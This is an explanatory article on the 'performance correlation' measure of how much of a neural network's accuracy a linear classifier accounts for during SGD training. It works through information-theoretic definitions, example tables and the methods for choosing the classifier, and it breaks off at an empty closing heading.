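# Measuring how much of a neural network's performance a linear classifier explains

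## What it means for a linear classifier to explain a network's performance

A neural network's output depends on a large number of adjustable weights, which training tunes using examples. Researchers who study training want to know what kind of rule the network follows during training as well as at the end. One approach is to compare the network with a much simpler rule, a linear classifier, and ask how much of the network's success the classifier accounts for. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun et al., 2019) introduced a measure of this that anyone with both sets of predictions can compute.

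Suppose a test consists of 1,000 photographs, 500 of animals and 500 of objects such as ships and trucks. A half-trained network labels 750 of them correctly, and so does a linear classifier. These numbers are invented, but Nakkiran and colleagues report about 75% accuracy for a linear classifier on a task of this kind, built from a standard collection of small images. The equal scores do not show that the network has so far learned only the linear classifier's rule. Both may be right about the same 750 photographs, or the network may be right about all 250 that the linear classifier gets wrong, plus 500 others.

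An anonymous reviewer made this point in the 2019 reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The reviewer described a network that begins by getting right exactly the examples the linear model gets wrong. Its accuracy might rise along the same curve as before, but the linear model would not explain it. So the comparison has to be made example by example, and the result needs a unit of measurement.

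### Training a classifier

Classification means assigning each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and binary classification uses two. A program receives a photograph as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, the dataset used for the animal task, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

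You can draw a linear classifier that has only two inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a buyer who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the classifier's decision boundary is a straight line across the square with the good mangoes on one side. A neural network also computes weighted sums, but in several layers with a non-linear function between them, so its boundary can bend.

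Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to find a network's weights. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the program takes a small batch of labelled examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which makes 20 steps per epoch. Training commonly runs for many epochs, and one can examine the network after any step t.

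Researchers keep some labelled examples out of training to use as a test set. The network's accuracy on this set estimates how well it generalises, meaning how well it does on new inputs. A network overfits when it matches its training examples, including their accidental patterns and wrong labels, so closely that it does worse on new ones.

### Performance in bits

Nakkiran and colleagues measure success in bits of information instead of percentages. The starting point is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something unknown. For a label Y that takes one value with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the entropy is

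h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If half the photographs in a pile show animals, there is 1 bit of uncertainty, or entropy, about whether a randomly drawn photograph shows one, the same as for a fair coin flip. If 90% show animals, the answer is easier to guess, and the entropy is 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when one learns something relevant. Write F for the network's predicted label, H(Y) for the entropy of Y, and H(Y|F) for the average uncertainty that remains once F is known. Then

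I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F).

In the example H(Y) is 1 bit. Assume that the network errs equally often on animals and objects. Whichever label it gives, that label is then right with probability 0.75, so the remaining uncertainty is h(0.75) = 0.811 bits and the network has supplied 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The same steps work for any accuracy, as long as the labels are balanced and the errors symmetric:

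I(F;Y) = 1 − h(accuracy).

Random guessing gives 0 bits, 90% accuracy gives 0.531 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Above 50% accuracy, the two scales rise together, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues treat the choice between them as making no qualitative difference. But they are not proportional. A network with 75% accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, yet has less than a fifth of the maximum bits, so a share of performance measured in bits is not the same as a share measured in accuracy. The formula also fails when one kind of error is more common than the other. A classifier that never mistakes an object for an animal is always right when it outputs "animal", and it can carry more information than an equally accurate classifier that makes both errors at the same rate.

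Conditional mutual information brings in the second classifier. Let L be the linear classifier's predicted label. Then

I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|L,F)

is what the network's answer still adds for someone who has already seen the linear classifier's answer. In their conference slides Nakkiran and colleagues gloss it as "unexplained accuracy". The table works it out for the two situations in the photograph example, with each kind of error spread evenly over animals and objects. The figures are calculations from the invented counts, not experimental results.

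| | Errors on the same photographs | Errors on different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 500 |
| Only the network right | 0 | 250 |
| Only the linear classifier right | 0 | 250 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 0 |
| Accuracy of each | 75% | 75% |
| I(F;Y) | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits |
| I(F;Y\|L) | 0 bits | 0.311 bits |

If the two classifiers make errors on the same photographs, they give identical labels, and the network's label adds no information to the linear classifier's. Suppose instead that their errors fall on different photographs. They then agree on 500 photographs and are right about all of them, which leaves no uncertainty there. They disagree on the other 500, where each is right half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty per photograph. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, down from 0.811 bits with the linear classifier alone, so the network's label supplies 0.311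 bits. This is more than it supplies by itself, because its agreement with the linear classifier now indicates that both are right.

The reviewer wondered whether the paper's measure, the performance correlation, would look much the same in a case like the right-hand column. It does not, because the measure is I(F;Y) minus I(F;Y|L), and the second term differs sharply between the two columns. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer said the question about the measure was settled.

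### The two claims

Nakkiran and colleagues restrict their two claims about training to "natural settings", meaning the kinds of network, starting weights and data that practitioners use. They train with plain SGD and leave out the standard techniques that push a network towards simplicity, so those techniques cannot cause the effect.

The first claim is that almost all of a network's early improvement comes from learning something correlated with a linear classifier. This phase ends at T0, the first training step at which the network's performance, I(F;Y), reaches that of the linear classifier, I(L;Y). In the photograph example, the network reaches 0.189 bits at T0. If the claim is right, the network's answers up to that step provide almost no information about Y beyond what the linear classifier's answers provide.

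A network can represent far more functions than a linear classifier can, so one could easily have expected its progress to be partly linear and partly nonlinear from the first step of training.

The second claim is about training after T0. Nakkiran and colleagues say that as the network becomes more accurate than the linear classifier, it mostly continues to do well on the examples that the linear classifier gets right, even when training continues until the network fits every training example. The network could also have improved by getting some of those examples wrong and a larger number of new ones right.

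The general idea predates 2019. One of the other NeurIPS reviewers remarked that researchers had long discussed a bias of SGD towards simple classifiers, and credited the paper with the first crisp formal statement of it. The reviewer who had questioned the measure remained unconvinced that the observations were new, and pointed to earlier work in which networks learn the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function first. That work makes it less surprising that a linear classifier explains a network's early performance, but it does not measure how much of the network's accuracy on real labels such a classifier accounts for.

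### Why the order of learning mattered

The background to the paper is a puzzle highlighted by *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on image collections whose correct labels they had replaced with random ones. One network was a version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

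Statistical theory traditionally explained generalisation by limits on the rules a method can express. A limited method cannot fit arbitrary data, so when it fits the training data, that is evidence that it will also do well on new data. A network that can fit random labels perfectly is not limited in this sense, yet it does well on new images when trained with true labels. Some settings of its weights fit every training example but fail on the test set. Training accuracy does not distinguish these settings from the ones that generalise, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the difference in the path that SGD takes.

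Together, the two claims partly answer the question. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,073 parameters, far fewer than the tens of thousands of training images, so it can memorise little, and its accuracy in training will mostly carry over to new images. If the network learns this classifier's correct answers first and never loses them, later memorisation cannot push its test accuracy far below the linear classifier's. With random labels, the network has no linear rule to learn that would also work on new images.

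This explains why a network does at least as well as a linear classifier, but not what a good network achieves beyond that. Nakkiran and colleagues say that a full account would have to extend to more complex models, and they leave open why SGD starts with a linear rule. A simple rule can also perform poorly. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the classical guarantee that a restricted class of classifiers will perform about as well on new data as on old, which doesn't help if the best classifier in the class is poor. The early phase is useful on photographs of animals and objects because a linear rule does reasonably well there.

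The same three philosophers argue that the larger puzzle was still open in August 2026. According to many current explanations, training favors the simplest of the networks that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual network to success on new data, and they suspect that the word "simplicity" is being used in place of an argument. Their criticism applies to any attempt to extend the 2019 result into a general theory, and much less to the measurement itself, which requires only a linear classifier and a test set.

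A preference for simple rules can also hinder learning. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, describe two artificial datasets that are equally easy for a network to represent. One of them contains a strong linear pattern. SGD picks up that pattern, and the network then has much more trouble learning the rest.

### Linear on the data, not everywhere

Later papers tend to compress the finding. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) says that networks start with a linear model and retain it to the end of training. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) says that a network's first predictions correlate highly with those of the best linear predictor. A reader could take the first wording to mean that the network is a linear classifier early in training, with a straight boundary. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly deny this. They say that the boundary may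 be very complicated, and that their claim concerns only how the network's predictions relate to a linear classifier's on the data.

Even on the data, the network and the linear classifier need not give the same label everywhere. In the first version of their paper, from May 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues described a linear classifier as "highly agreeing with the network's predictions". In the conference version that December, they narrowed this to agreement between the correct predictions of the two. The narrower wording fits the measure better. Suppose a network gives the same labels as the 75% linear classifier, except that a random fifth of them are flipped. It would be right 65% of the time and disagree with the linear classifier on 20% of the photographs. Yet I(F;Y|L) would be zero, because the flips carry no information about the true labels, so the linear classifier would explain everything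 the network gets right beyond chance.

The paper illustrates the bent boundary with a small network, three layers of width 100, trained on artificial data. The points follow a bell curve along what is essentially a single line. A linear classifier labels them, and a random 10% of the labels are then made wrong. After a few hundred steps of SGD, the network's decision boundary is strongly curved in the regions away from the points, where there are no training examples to constrain it. Among the points, the network's labels closely match a linear classifier's, so the linear classifier explains the predictions on this data well even though the network is far from linear. A measure computed from test examples drawn from the same line cannot detect the curve.

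## The performance correlation: definition and properties

Someone who sees both the network's label F and the linear classifier's label L for a photograph knows at least as much about the true label Y as someone who sees only one of them. Write I(F,L;Y) for the information in the pair. It makes no difference which label arrives first, so the total splits in two ways:

I(F,L;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(F;Y|L)

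I(F,L;Y) = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y|F)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The top line just adds up two drops in uncertainty. Learning L lowers the uncertainty about Y from H(Y) to H(Y|L), and learning F as well lowers it to H(Y|L,F). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for the network's performance gives

I(F;Y) = I(F;Y|L) + [I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F)].

Nakkiran and colleagues read I(F;Y|L) as the part of the network's success that the linear classifier cannot explain. The bracket is everything else, and they call it the performance correlation:

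μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L) = I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F).

Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives the explained ratio.

### Other forms, and the upper bounds

By the chain rule, I(F;Y|L) equals I(F,L;Y) − I(L;Y). Putting that into the definition turns μ into an overlap:

μ = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y) − I(F,L;Y).

Add what each classifier supplies alone, subtract what they supply together, and what remains is the information that the sum counted twice. The conference paper also gives a form that starts from how well the two classifiers predict each other:

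μ = I(F;L) − I(F;L|Y).

Expanding both this expression and the definition into entropies of F gives H(F) − H(F|Y) − H(F|L) + H(F|L,Y), so the two are equal. If F and L are identical and 75% accurate on each class of a balanced test set, they share 1 bit of information, because L determines F. L also determines F within the animals alone or the objects alone, where they share 0.811 bits. The remaining 0.189 bits are the part of their agreement that relates to the true label.

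Swapping F and L leaves μ unchanged, so one could equally say that the network explains the linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues choose to attribute the shared part to L because L is the simpler model. Only the explained ratio treats F and L differently, because it divides by the network's information and not the linear classifier's.

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so the forms of μ imply that it cannot exceed I(F;Y), I(L;Y) or I(F;L). The I(L;Y) bound matters when interpreting the explained ratio late in training. If a linear classifier has 75% accuracy and a network has 90%, I(L;Y) is 0.189 bits and I(F;Y) is 0.531 bits, so the ratio can be at most 0.36 even if the network has kept everything it learned first. A falling ratio after T0 is therefore not evidence of forgetting. This is why the second claim of Nakkiran and colleagues concerns μ itself, which they expect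 to level off near I(L;Y).

μ depends on nothing but the three labels of each example. Two networks with different weights, or different numbers of layers, have the same μ if they label the data identically. Nakkiran and colleagues count this as an advantage over earlier measures of complexity, which depend on how a network represents its function or on its behaviour away from the data. The price is that μ ignores how confident the network was. A photograph that it barely called an animal counts the same as one it was sure about.

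### Why agreement between F and L is not enough

A reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether the mutual information between the two sets of predictions, I(F;L), would work just as well. It is simpler and at first appears to measure the same thing. After Nakkiran and colleagues replied, the reviewer suggested adding the discussion to the paper. The conference version includes the comparison and the form of μ that contains I(F;L), both of which are missing from the first version of May 2019.

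Their example is a network that is a noisy copy of the linear classifier. When L is 0, F is also 0. When L is 1, the network outputs 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise, regardless of the photograph. If p = 0.2 and the linear classifier is right 75% of the time on both classes, I(F;L) works out to 0.108 bits out of a possible 1, so the two classifiers seem to have little in common. The network also performs poorly, with 55% accuracy and I(F;Y) = 0.021 bits, but all of those 0.021 bits come from L. As with the randomly flipped labels in the previous section, I(F;Y|L) = 0, so μ = I(F;Y) and the explained ratio is 1. I(F;L) is low because of the network's noise, which is not what we want to measure.

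I(F;L) can also mislead in the other direction, by being positive when the network has no performance to explain. Suppose the linear classifier is right about 750 of 1,000 photographs, and the network gives the same answer except on 250 of those 750, where it gives the opposite one. The two agree on 750 photographs and I(F;L) is 0.189 bits, but the network is right on exactly half the photographs and its answers carry no information about the true labels.

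If I(F;L) = 0, then μ = −I(F;L|Y), so μ is zero or negative. The reviewer also supposed that μ must be zero in this case, which is nearly right. In the photograph example from the previous section, the network and the linear classifier err on different photographs and agree on 500 of 1,000. Neither one's label helps to predict the other's, so I(F;L) = 0, but μ is −0.123 bits.

### A formula for balanced labels

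That last figure comes from a formula that needs only four counts. Let

- a be the fraction of examples on which both are right,
- b the fraction on which only the network is right,
- c the fraction on which only the linear classifier is right,
- d the fraction on which both are wrong.

Assume that half the examples belong to each class and that a, b, c and d are the same within each class. Consider someone who sees both labels. On a fraction a + d of the examples the labels agree, and the shared label is right with probability a/(a+d). On the other b + c they disagree, and the network is the one to believe with probability b/(b+c). Averaging the uncertainty that remains in the two cases and taking it from the original 1 bit gives

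I(F,L;Y) = 1 − (a+d) h(a/(a+d)) − (b+c) h(b/(b+c)),

where h is the entropy function from before. The network's accuracy is a + b and the linear classifier's is a + c, so

μ = [1 − h(a+b)] + [1 − h(a+c)] − I(F,L;Y).

The table applies this to two classifiers that are each right 75% of the time, so each alone has 0.189 bits. The values are calculated from chosen counts, not measured.

| Relation between the errors | a | b | c | d | I(F,L;Y) | μ | Explained ratio |
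|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical predictions | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.80 |
| Independent errors | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.332 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| Never wrong together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.123 | −0.65 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, and only the overlap changes. μ rises steadily as the two classifiers share more errors.

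When the two classifiers' errors are independent, μ is 0.046 bits rather than zero. The classifiers still agree more often than not because both tend to predict the correct label, so some of the information they provide about it overlaps. Within a class, neither classifier's prediction helps to predict the other's, so I(F;L|Y) is zero and μ equals I(F;L). Two classifiers of this accuracy with independent errors would therefore have an explained ratio of 0.24, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues compare their results with a null model.

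### A network that learns what the linear classifier gets wrong

The formula also shows how far μ can address the same reviewer's other objection, about a network that first learns exactly the examples the linear classifier misses. Suppose the linear classifier gets 750 of 1,000 photographs right, and the network gets all of the other 250 right. The value of μ then depends on how many of the 750 the network also gets right. These figures are again calculations.

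| Right among the 750 | Network's accuracy | I(F;Y) | μ | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 250 | 50% | 0 | −0.123 | undefined |
| 350 | 60% | 0.029 | −0.157 | −5.4 |
| 500 | 75% | 0.189 | −0.123 | −0.65 |
| 650 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| 750 | 100% | 1 | 0.189 | 0.19 |

When a network is better than chance but still imperfect, μ shows whether it follows the linear classifier. At 60% or 75% accuracy, a network that does not follow it has a μ below zero, while one that does would have a μ close to its whole performance. At 90% accuracy, the first network's μ is 0.022 bits, compared with 0.164 bits for a network that gets right all 750 photographs the linear classifier does, plus 150 more.

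In the top row, the network is right only where the linear classifier is wrong. It gives the opposite label on every photograph, yet the explained ratio is 1. This is because mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels are called, and either classifier's label can be found by switching the other's. The measure is therefore misleading in the reviewer's scenario, taken literally. But such a network is right only 25% of the time, far below guessing, so the problem would be obvious to anyone who plotted accuracy next to μ.

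In the 90% comparison, the network that is right on every photograph the linear classifier gets right has μ = 0.164, which is below the linear classifier's I(L;Y) of 0.189. The two would be equal only if L added no information about Y once F is known. Here L adds a little, because the network is certainly right when the two disagree, and when they agree, their shared label is slightly less likely to be right than the network's label considered alone. So the informal version of the second claim, that the network keeps doing well on what the linear classifier gets right, is close to but not the same as the formal version, that μ stays near I(L;Y).

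### Negative values, redundancy and synergy

A negative value of μ seems wrong for a measure of overlap. In a footnote, Nakkiran and colleagues concede that negative values "slightly complicated" their interpretation of μ, but add that μ is never negative under weak assumptions that hold in practice. They give two examples of such assumptions, but neither quite guarantees that μ is nonnegative.

One assumption is that both classifiers have significant test accuracy. For two equally accurate classifiers, with balanced labels and errors spread as above, the worst case is that they never misclassify the same input. μ is then negative at every accuracy between 50% and about 82%. A linear classifier on the animal task, at about 75%, is below this upper limit. The other assumption is that H(Y|F,L) is at least as large as the smaller of H(Y|F) and H(Y|L). Knowing both classifiers' outputs can never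 leave more uncertainty about Y than knowing one, so the condition holds only with equality, when one classifier adds no information about Y to the other. μ is certainly non-negative in that case, but that is also the case the measurement is supposed to test for.

If the network and the linear classifier are equally accurate, μ cannot be negative as long as they are wrong together at least as often as they would be with independent errors. When the errors are independent, μ equals I(F;L), which is never negative, and μ rises as more of the errors coincide. At 75% accuracy, independent errors would coincide on 6.25% of examples, but μ stays positive until the overlap falls to about 3.6%.

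The quantity that Nakkiran and colleagues call performance correlation was known under other names long before 2019, and the meaning of its negative values was already a familiar question. The first version of their paper mentions no precursor. In the conference version, they note that the quantity can be thought of as a generalisation of mutual information to several variables, and cite two earlier works. In *Multivariate information transmission*, McGill (1954) used transmitted information to measure association in contingency tables with more than two dimensions, such as a count of test examples by F, L and Y. Anthony Bell's *The co-information lattice* (2003) calls the quantity co-information, which is the version with the same sign as μ.

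At one extreme, F, L and Y are three copies of one fair coin toss, so either label alone determines Y and co-information is +1 bit. At the other, F and L are independent fair coin tosses and Y is 1 exactly when they differ (the exclusive-or function, XOR). Neither label alone then gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it, and co-information is −1 bit. Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) treat these cases as the pure forms of redundancy and synergy in *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, a review of such measures for neuroscientists.

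Most cases are mixtures, and Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to take them apart, known as partial information decomposition. They divide what two sources supply about a target into four parts. In the present terms, redundancy R is what either label supplies, U_F and U_L are what only the network's or only the linear classifier's label supplies, and synergy S is what comes only from seeing the two together. Then

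I(F;Y) = R + U_F

I(L;Y) = R + U_L

I(F,L;Y) = R + U_F + U_L + S.

Put these into μ = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y) − I(F,L;Y), and both unique parts cancel:

μ = R − S.

Williams and Beer state the same result with the opposite sign, since their interaction information is I(F;Y|L) − I(F;Y). They object that this single number mixes redundancy with synergy, which can occur at once, and the objection applies to μ too. They construct a case with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero even though the sources share information. In the photograph example, the information revealed by whether the two labels agree is synergy of this kind.

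The same equations affect how to interpret the unexplained part, I(F;Y|L). It equals U_F + S, so it includes both the information about Y that only the network's label provides and the information available only from the two labels together. All of it can fairly be called unexplained in the sense that F adds it for someone who already has L. But it can exceed the information that the network alone has and the linear classifier lacks. In the photograph example, I(F;Y|L) was larger than the network's entire performance.

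It would therefore be good to report R and S separately, but the equations have four unknowns and only three measurable quantities. *Nonnegative Decomposition* fills the gap by defining redundancy as the average, over values of Y, of the smaller amount of information that either source supplies about that value. In the table of 75% classifiers, both classifiers supply the same amount of information about each class, so redundancy is 0.189 bits in every row, even when the errors are independent, and the fall in μ from row to row is due entirely to rising synergy. By this definition, two classifiers with independent errors can be completely redundant, which many people would not accept.

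The decomposition can be defined in other ways. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes that its structure does not determine the values of its parts. Rebbin and colleagues compare seven definitions on a test case with two fair binary inputs and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Redundancy ranges from 0.104 to 0.561 bits and synergy from 0.292 to 0.750 bits, but redundancy minus synergy is −0.189 bits under every definition, within rounding. Researchers have largely given up on agreeing on one definition, according to the review, though several definitions give strongly correlated values on real neural data.

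*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) describes co-information as the traditional way to quantify redundancy and synergy together. This favours μ here, because computing it requires no contested choice, and two people with the same predictions will get the same value. However, μ gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, not the amount of each.

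The interpretation as redundancy minus synergy also holds only for three variables. Williams and Beer show that it fails when the formula is extended to four, as it would be to measure how much of a network's performance two simple classifiers explain. The extended quantity is +1 bit both for four copies of one coin toss, which are purely redundant, and for a four-variable version of XOR, which is purely synergistic. Treating the two classifiers as a single L avoids the problem by keeping the number of variables at three.

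### What a ratio of 1 rules out, and what 0.8 leaves open

An explained ratio of 1 means I(F;Y|L) = 0. Among the photographs that the linear classifier labels as animals, the network's label F is then independent of the true label Y, and the same holds among those it labels as objects. If the network has begun to correct the linear classifier, changing wrong labels more often than right ones, F carries information about Y that L does not, and the ratio is below 1.

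At T0, the network has as much information about the labels as the linear classifier does. If the labels are balanced and the errors are symmetric, a ratio of exactly 1 then requires the two to give identical labels on every example or opposite labels on every example, because randomly flipping the network's labels would lower its accuracy. Before T0, the network has less information, so a noisy copy of the linear classifier can also have a ratio of 1.

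The flips in a noisy copy need not be random. They could follow a complicated curved rule on the pixels, as long as that rule is independent of the true label among the photographs to which L gives the same label. μ would not reflect this rule, which is appropriate for a measure of explained performance but makes μ unsuitable for measuring what the network computes.

The highest ratio that Nakkiran and colleagues report at T0 for a linear classifier is 0.80, so ratios of exactly 1 are not much of a concern in practice. If both classifiers are 75% accurate and their errors are symmetric, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to the second row of the table of error patterns. Of 1,000 photographs, both classifiers are right about 675 and wrong about 175, only the network is right about 75, and only the linear classifier is right about the other 75. The linear classifier therefore leaves a fifth of the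 information unexplained, but it is wrong on only a tenth of the photographs that the network gets right.

The amount of overlap that a given ratio represents depends on the network's accuracy, so it can change considerably during training. If a network has so far reached only 65% accuracy and the linear classifier is the same, then by the same formula, a ratio of 0.8 means that the network correctly classifies about 105 of the 250 photographs the linear classifier misses. A pure noisy copy at that accuracy would get 50 of them right by chance. A ratio of 0.8 therefore does not mean "80% of the photographs" or "80% of the correct answers".

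An explained ratio of 0.8 does not show that the remaining 20% is nonlinear. Suppose two people sort mangoes, one by colour alone and the other by softness alone, and each is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that colour and softness vary independently among the good mangoes, and also among the bad ones, so that the sorters' errors are independent. If we treat one sorter as the network and the other as the linear classifier, the explained ratio is only 0.24, even though both sorters use linear rules. This happens because μ compares the network with one particular linear classifier. A network that follows a different one, equally simple and accurate, will seem to have learned something a linear rule cannot explain. The unexplained 20% might be the first sign of a nonlinear boundary, or it might mean only that the experimenter chose a different linear classifier from the one the network follows.

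## Choosing and fitting the linear classifier

Nakkiran and colleagues chose their classifier L in one of two ways, depending on whether one linear classifier was clearly best for the task or several did about equally well.

### The four tasks

Their 2019 experiments used four binary tasks: two from CIFAR-10, one from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), and one artificial. The last column is calculated from the rounded accuracies, assuming balanced labels and symmetric errors.

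| Task | Numbers per input | Best linear accuracy | I(L;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 784 | about 87% | 0.443 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 3,072 | about 75% | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five classes | 3,072 | about 58% | 0.019 |
| High-dimensional sinusoid | 100 | about 80% | 0.278 |

For the animal task, Nakkiran and colleagues used all four object classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) but only four of the six animal classes (bird, cat, dog and horse), so that both sides have the same number of images. The other CIFAR-10 split is alphabetical, with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer on one side and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks on the other. Similar-looking classes such as cats and dogs therefore have opposite labels, and a linear classifier does little better than guessing.

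In the artificial task, each input x is a list of 100 random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label is the sign of

⟨w,x⟩ + sin⟨w′,x⟩,

where ⟨w,x⟩ is a weighted sum of the numbers. Without the sine term a linear classifier could be perfect. The sine term puts waves in the boundary. The weight vector w has length 1 and w′ is perpendicular to it, but Nakkiran and colleagues do not give the length of w′, which sets how quickly the waves repeat. By calculation, the best linear accuracy is about 77% when w′ is very long and approaches 100% as it shrinks, so anyone rebuilding the task has to tune the length to match the reported 80%.

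### Two ways to fit L

For three of the tasks, according to Nakkiran and colleagues, there is a unique best linear classifier. They approximate it by training on the true labels. SGD adjusts the weights to reduce the logistic loss,

log(1 + e^(−ys)),

where s is the classifier's weighted sum and y is the true label, written as +1 or −1. The loss is near zero when s is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as s moves the wrong way. SGD cannot work on accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every label as it was.

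On the alphabetical task, several linear classifiers perform about equally well, and the one the network learns could depend on its initial weights. For this task, Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the linear classifier closest to the network. They defined T0 as the training step at which the network performs as well as the best linear classifier. They used the network at T0 to label the training images, and trained the linear classifier L on those labels instead of the true ones. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they rounded to get a label. Training L on the unrounded numbers did not affect the results.

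This method requires a new L whenever training starts from new random weights, because each run produces a different network. Timing also matters because once a network fits every training image, its labels for those images are the true labels, so fitting L to the network would be the same as fitting L to the true labels. At T0 on the alphabetical task, the network still mislabels roughly 42% of images, and its mistakes help to show which linear rule it resembles.

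### Why linear classifiers tie

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example in which several linear classifiers tie exactly for the best accuracy. One hundred points sit at the corners of a square, 25 at each. The points at two diagonally opposite corners are positive and the rest are negative, so no straight line separates the classes. A linear classifier can get at most 75 points right, by separating one corner from the other three, labeling it correctly and giving the other three the opposite label. Four classifiers do this, each wrong at a different corner, so any two of them disagree on 50 points.

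Suppose a network has learned exactly one of these four, so it is perfectly linear on the data. The table gives the results, calculated from the example, of comparing the network with each possible L.

| Choice of L | I(L;Y) | μ | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own classifier | 0.311 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Either classifier that is wrong at a neighbouring corner | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0.39 |
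| The classifier that is wrong at the opposite corner | 0.311 | −0.377 | −1.21 |

Each makes only one kind of error, so at 75% accuracy it supplies 0.311 bits rather than 0.189. An experimenter who picked L by accuracy alone could report any of these three ratios for the same network.

Real data rarely have such symmetry, but near-ties are still possible when accuracy is low. When two binary classifiers disagree on an example, one of them must be wrong, so the share of examples they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues use this to show that a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best classifier's can disagree with it on a share of examples no larger than twice the best error rate, plus ε. Two classifiers with 87% accuracy on the MNIST task can therefore disagree on at most 26% of images, while two with 58% accuracy can disagree on up to 84%.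 The limit for the animal task is 50%, so its accuracy alone does not rule out ties.

Even when a single linear classifier is the most accurate, others can be nearly as accurate and make different predictions. How much they differ in practice has to be measured. On data about criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people.

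Noise is one source of near-ties. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that when labels are noisier, the near-best models tend to differ more in their predictions. The alphabetical CIFAR-10 labels are not random, but no linear rule accounts for most of their variation, which may have a similar effect. This is only an analogy, and according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise-free problems may not have as many equally good models.

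When several linear rules work about equally well on the training data, the random initial weights can determine which one SGD moves towards, and the order of the data might too. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 network on images from 100 classes, then repeated the first epoch with the same initial weights but a different data order. The classes that the network predicted most often changed from "sea" and "possum" to "road" and "bear".

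### The circularity concern

If an experimenter fits L to the network before testing whether L explains it, some resemblance is built in. Scoring on test images limits this problem, because matching the network's answers on particular training images does not help L there. Requiring L to be linear limits it further, because no choice of weights would reproduce the network's success at T0 on new images if that success came from a strongly nonlinear pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore call it "a highly non-trivial fact" that some linear classifier accounts for most of the network's performance.

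Even when the classifier is evaluated on test images, the experimenter has still searched all linear classifiers for the one most like this network. A high explained ratio therefore supports the claim that some linear classifier explains the network, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues formally state it. It does not show that the network has learned the classifier one would get by fitting to the true labels. The fitted L also copies some of the network's mistakes, so it may perform worse than the best linear classifier, although Nakkiran and colleagues report that they could often find an L that performed close to the best.

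Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, choose a linear model without fitting it to the network. They start the linear model with all its weights at zero, train it on the true labels at a matching learning rate, and compare it with the network at each step. They prove that for two-layer networks, suitably random inputs and any bounded labels, the two give nearly the same outputs early in training. If the inputs vary enough in every direction, the match lasts until the linear model is nearly optimal.

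Hu and colleagues also tested networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The networks and the linear model had almost identical test losses for the first 1,000 steps. This is good evidence that the resemblance does not depend on fitting L to the network, but it does not show how networks break ties. In their theory, they set the initial weights so that the network outputs zero for every input, which removes one way for random initial weights to affect how ties are broken. For some networks, the linear model also needs an extra input that depends on the overall size of x, so it is no longer linear in the raw features.

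### What counts as the best L

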